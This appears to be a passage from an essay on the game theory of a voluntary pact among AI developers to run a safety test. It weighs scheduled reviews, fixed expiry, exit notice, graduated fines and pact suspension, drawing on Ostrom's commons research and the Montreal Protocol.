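A developer is more willing to sign a rule it doubts if evidence can end the rule. Suppose the doubter's estimate of 2 points reflects a 40 percent chance that the test works as well as the believer thinks and a 60 percent chance that it does nothing. If the firms must run the test for all ten rounds, the doubter expects to lose 20. Now suppose a trial reports after two rounds, and the test is dropped if it proves useless. The doubter expects to lose 4 in those two rounds, but then has a 40 percent chance of gaining 4 in each of the other eight, which is worth 12.8. It expects to gain 8.8 overall, so it would sign without any payment. If the review came later than the fourth round, the doubter would expect an overall loss.

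Scheduled reviews also make the pact less likely to continue, which weakens the threat of ending it. Suppose a review takes place before every release and has a 20 percent chance of ending the pact, whether through new evidence, error or lobbying. The patient firm's δ then falls from 0.95 to 0.76. Two believers would still comply, since they need only 0.6, but the package would fail.

A fixed expiry date has a similar problem. In the last round there is no future cooperation to lose, so both firms skip the test. Because they can foresee this, the threat to end cooperation has no force in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fines can keep the firms testing through the last round, and so can a pact that renews automatically unless most members vote to end it. If renewal needs every member's signature, the doubter gets a new veto each time.

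Requiring notice before exit removes the reward for leaving suddenly. If a firm can leave and skip the test on the same day, it gets 10. If it has to give notice, its rival can stop testing at the same moment, and the firm that leaves gets 0. The notice period should therefore be at least as long as the rival needs to change its plans. Making it much longer would discourage doubters from signing, because a firm that has decided the test is useless would lose another 6 in each extra round. Notice doesn't prevent secret breaches, which still require auditors and fines.

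Graduated penalties protect a pact from honest mistakes. If auditors have a 5 percent chance per round of wrongly finding any given firm in breach, a five-firm pact with a grim trigger has only about an 8 percent chance of surviving ten rounds. Ostrom and her colleagues compared dozens of fisheries and irrigation systems and found none whose users relied on a grim trigger. Long-lasting systems typically had small penalties for a first offence and larger ones for repeat offenders.

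Small first penalties suit late reports and incomplete records better than a skipped test. A fishery can survive one person's extra catch, but a single untested model might cause a disaster. A small fine may also fail to deter, since if the fine for a first breach is 4 and auditors detect half of breaches, a believer that skips the test once still comes out 4 ahead.

The firms could also suspend the pact temporarily instead of ending it. At a δ of 0.95, two rounds without the pact are enough to deter a believer, but the package needs ten, or about five years. Neither firm takes the precautions during a suspension, so the punishment also falls on the people an accident would hurt, whereas a fine falls only on the firm that broke the rule.

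Making the pact easy to revise therefore helps persuade the doubter to sign, but makes the signature worth less. One way to reduce this tension is to make the test easy to replace but the duty to test hard to leave. Under the Montreal Protocol, members regularly review the science, and a large majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered for all members. An AI pact could let an independent panel replace the virus test whenever a trial shows another test is better, but require a year's notice to leave the pact. Reviews would then lower δ less, since the pact would continue with a different test. This would satisfy a developer that objects to the virus questions. But a developer that thinks no available test works would still want to leave, and only the fines would give it a reason to comply during its year of notice.
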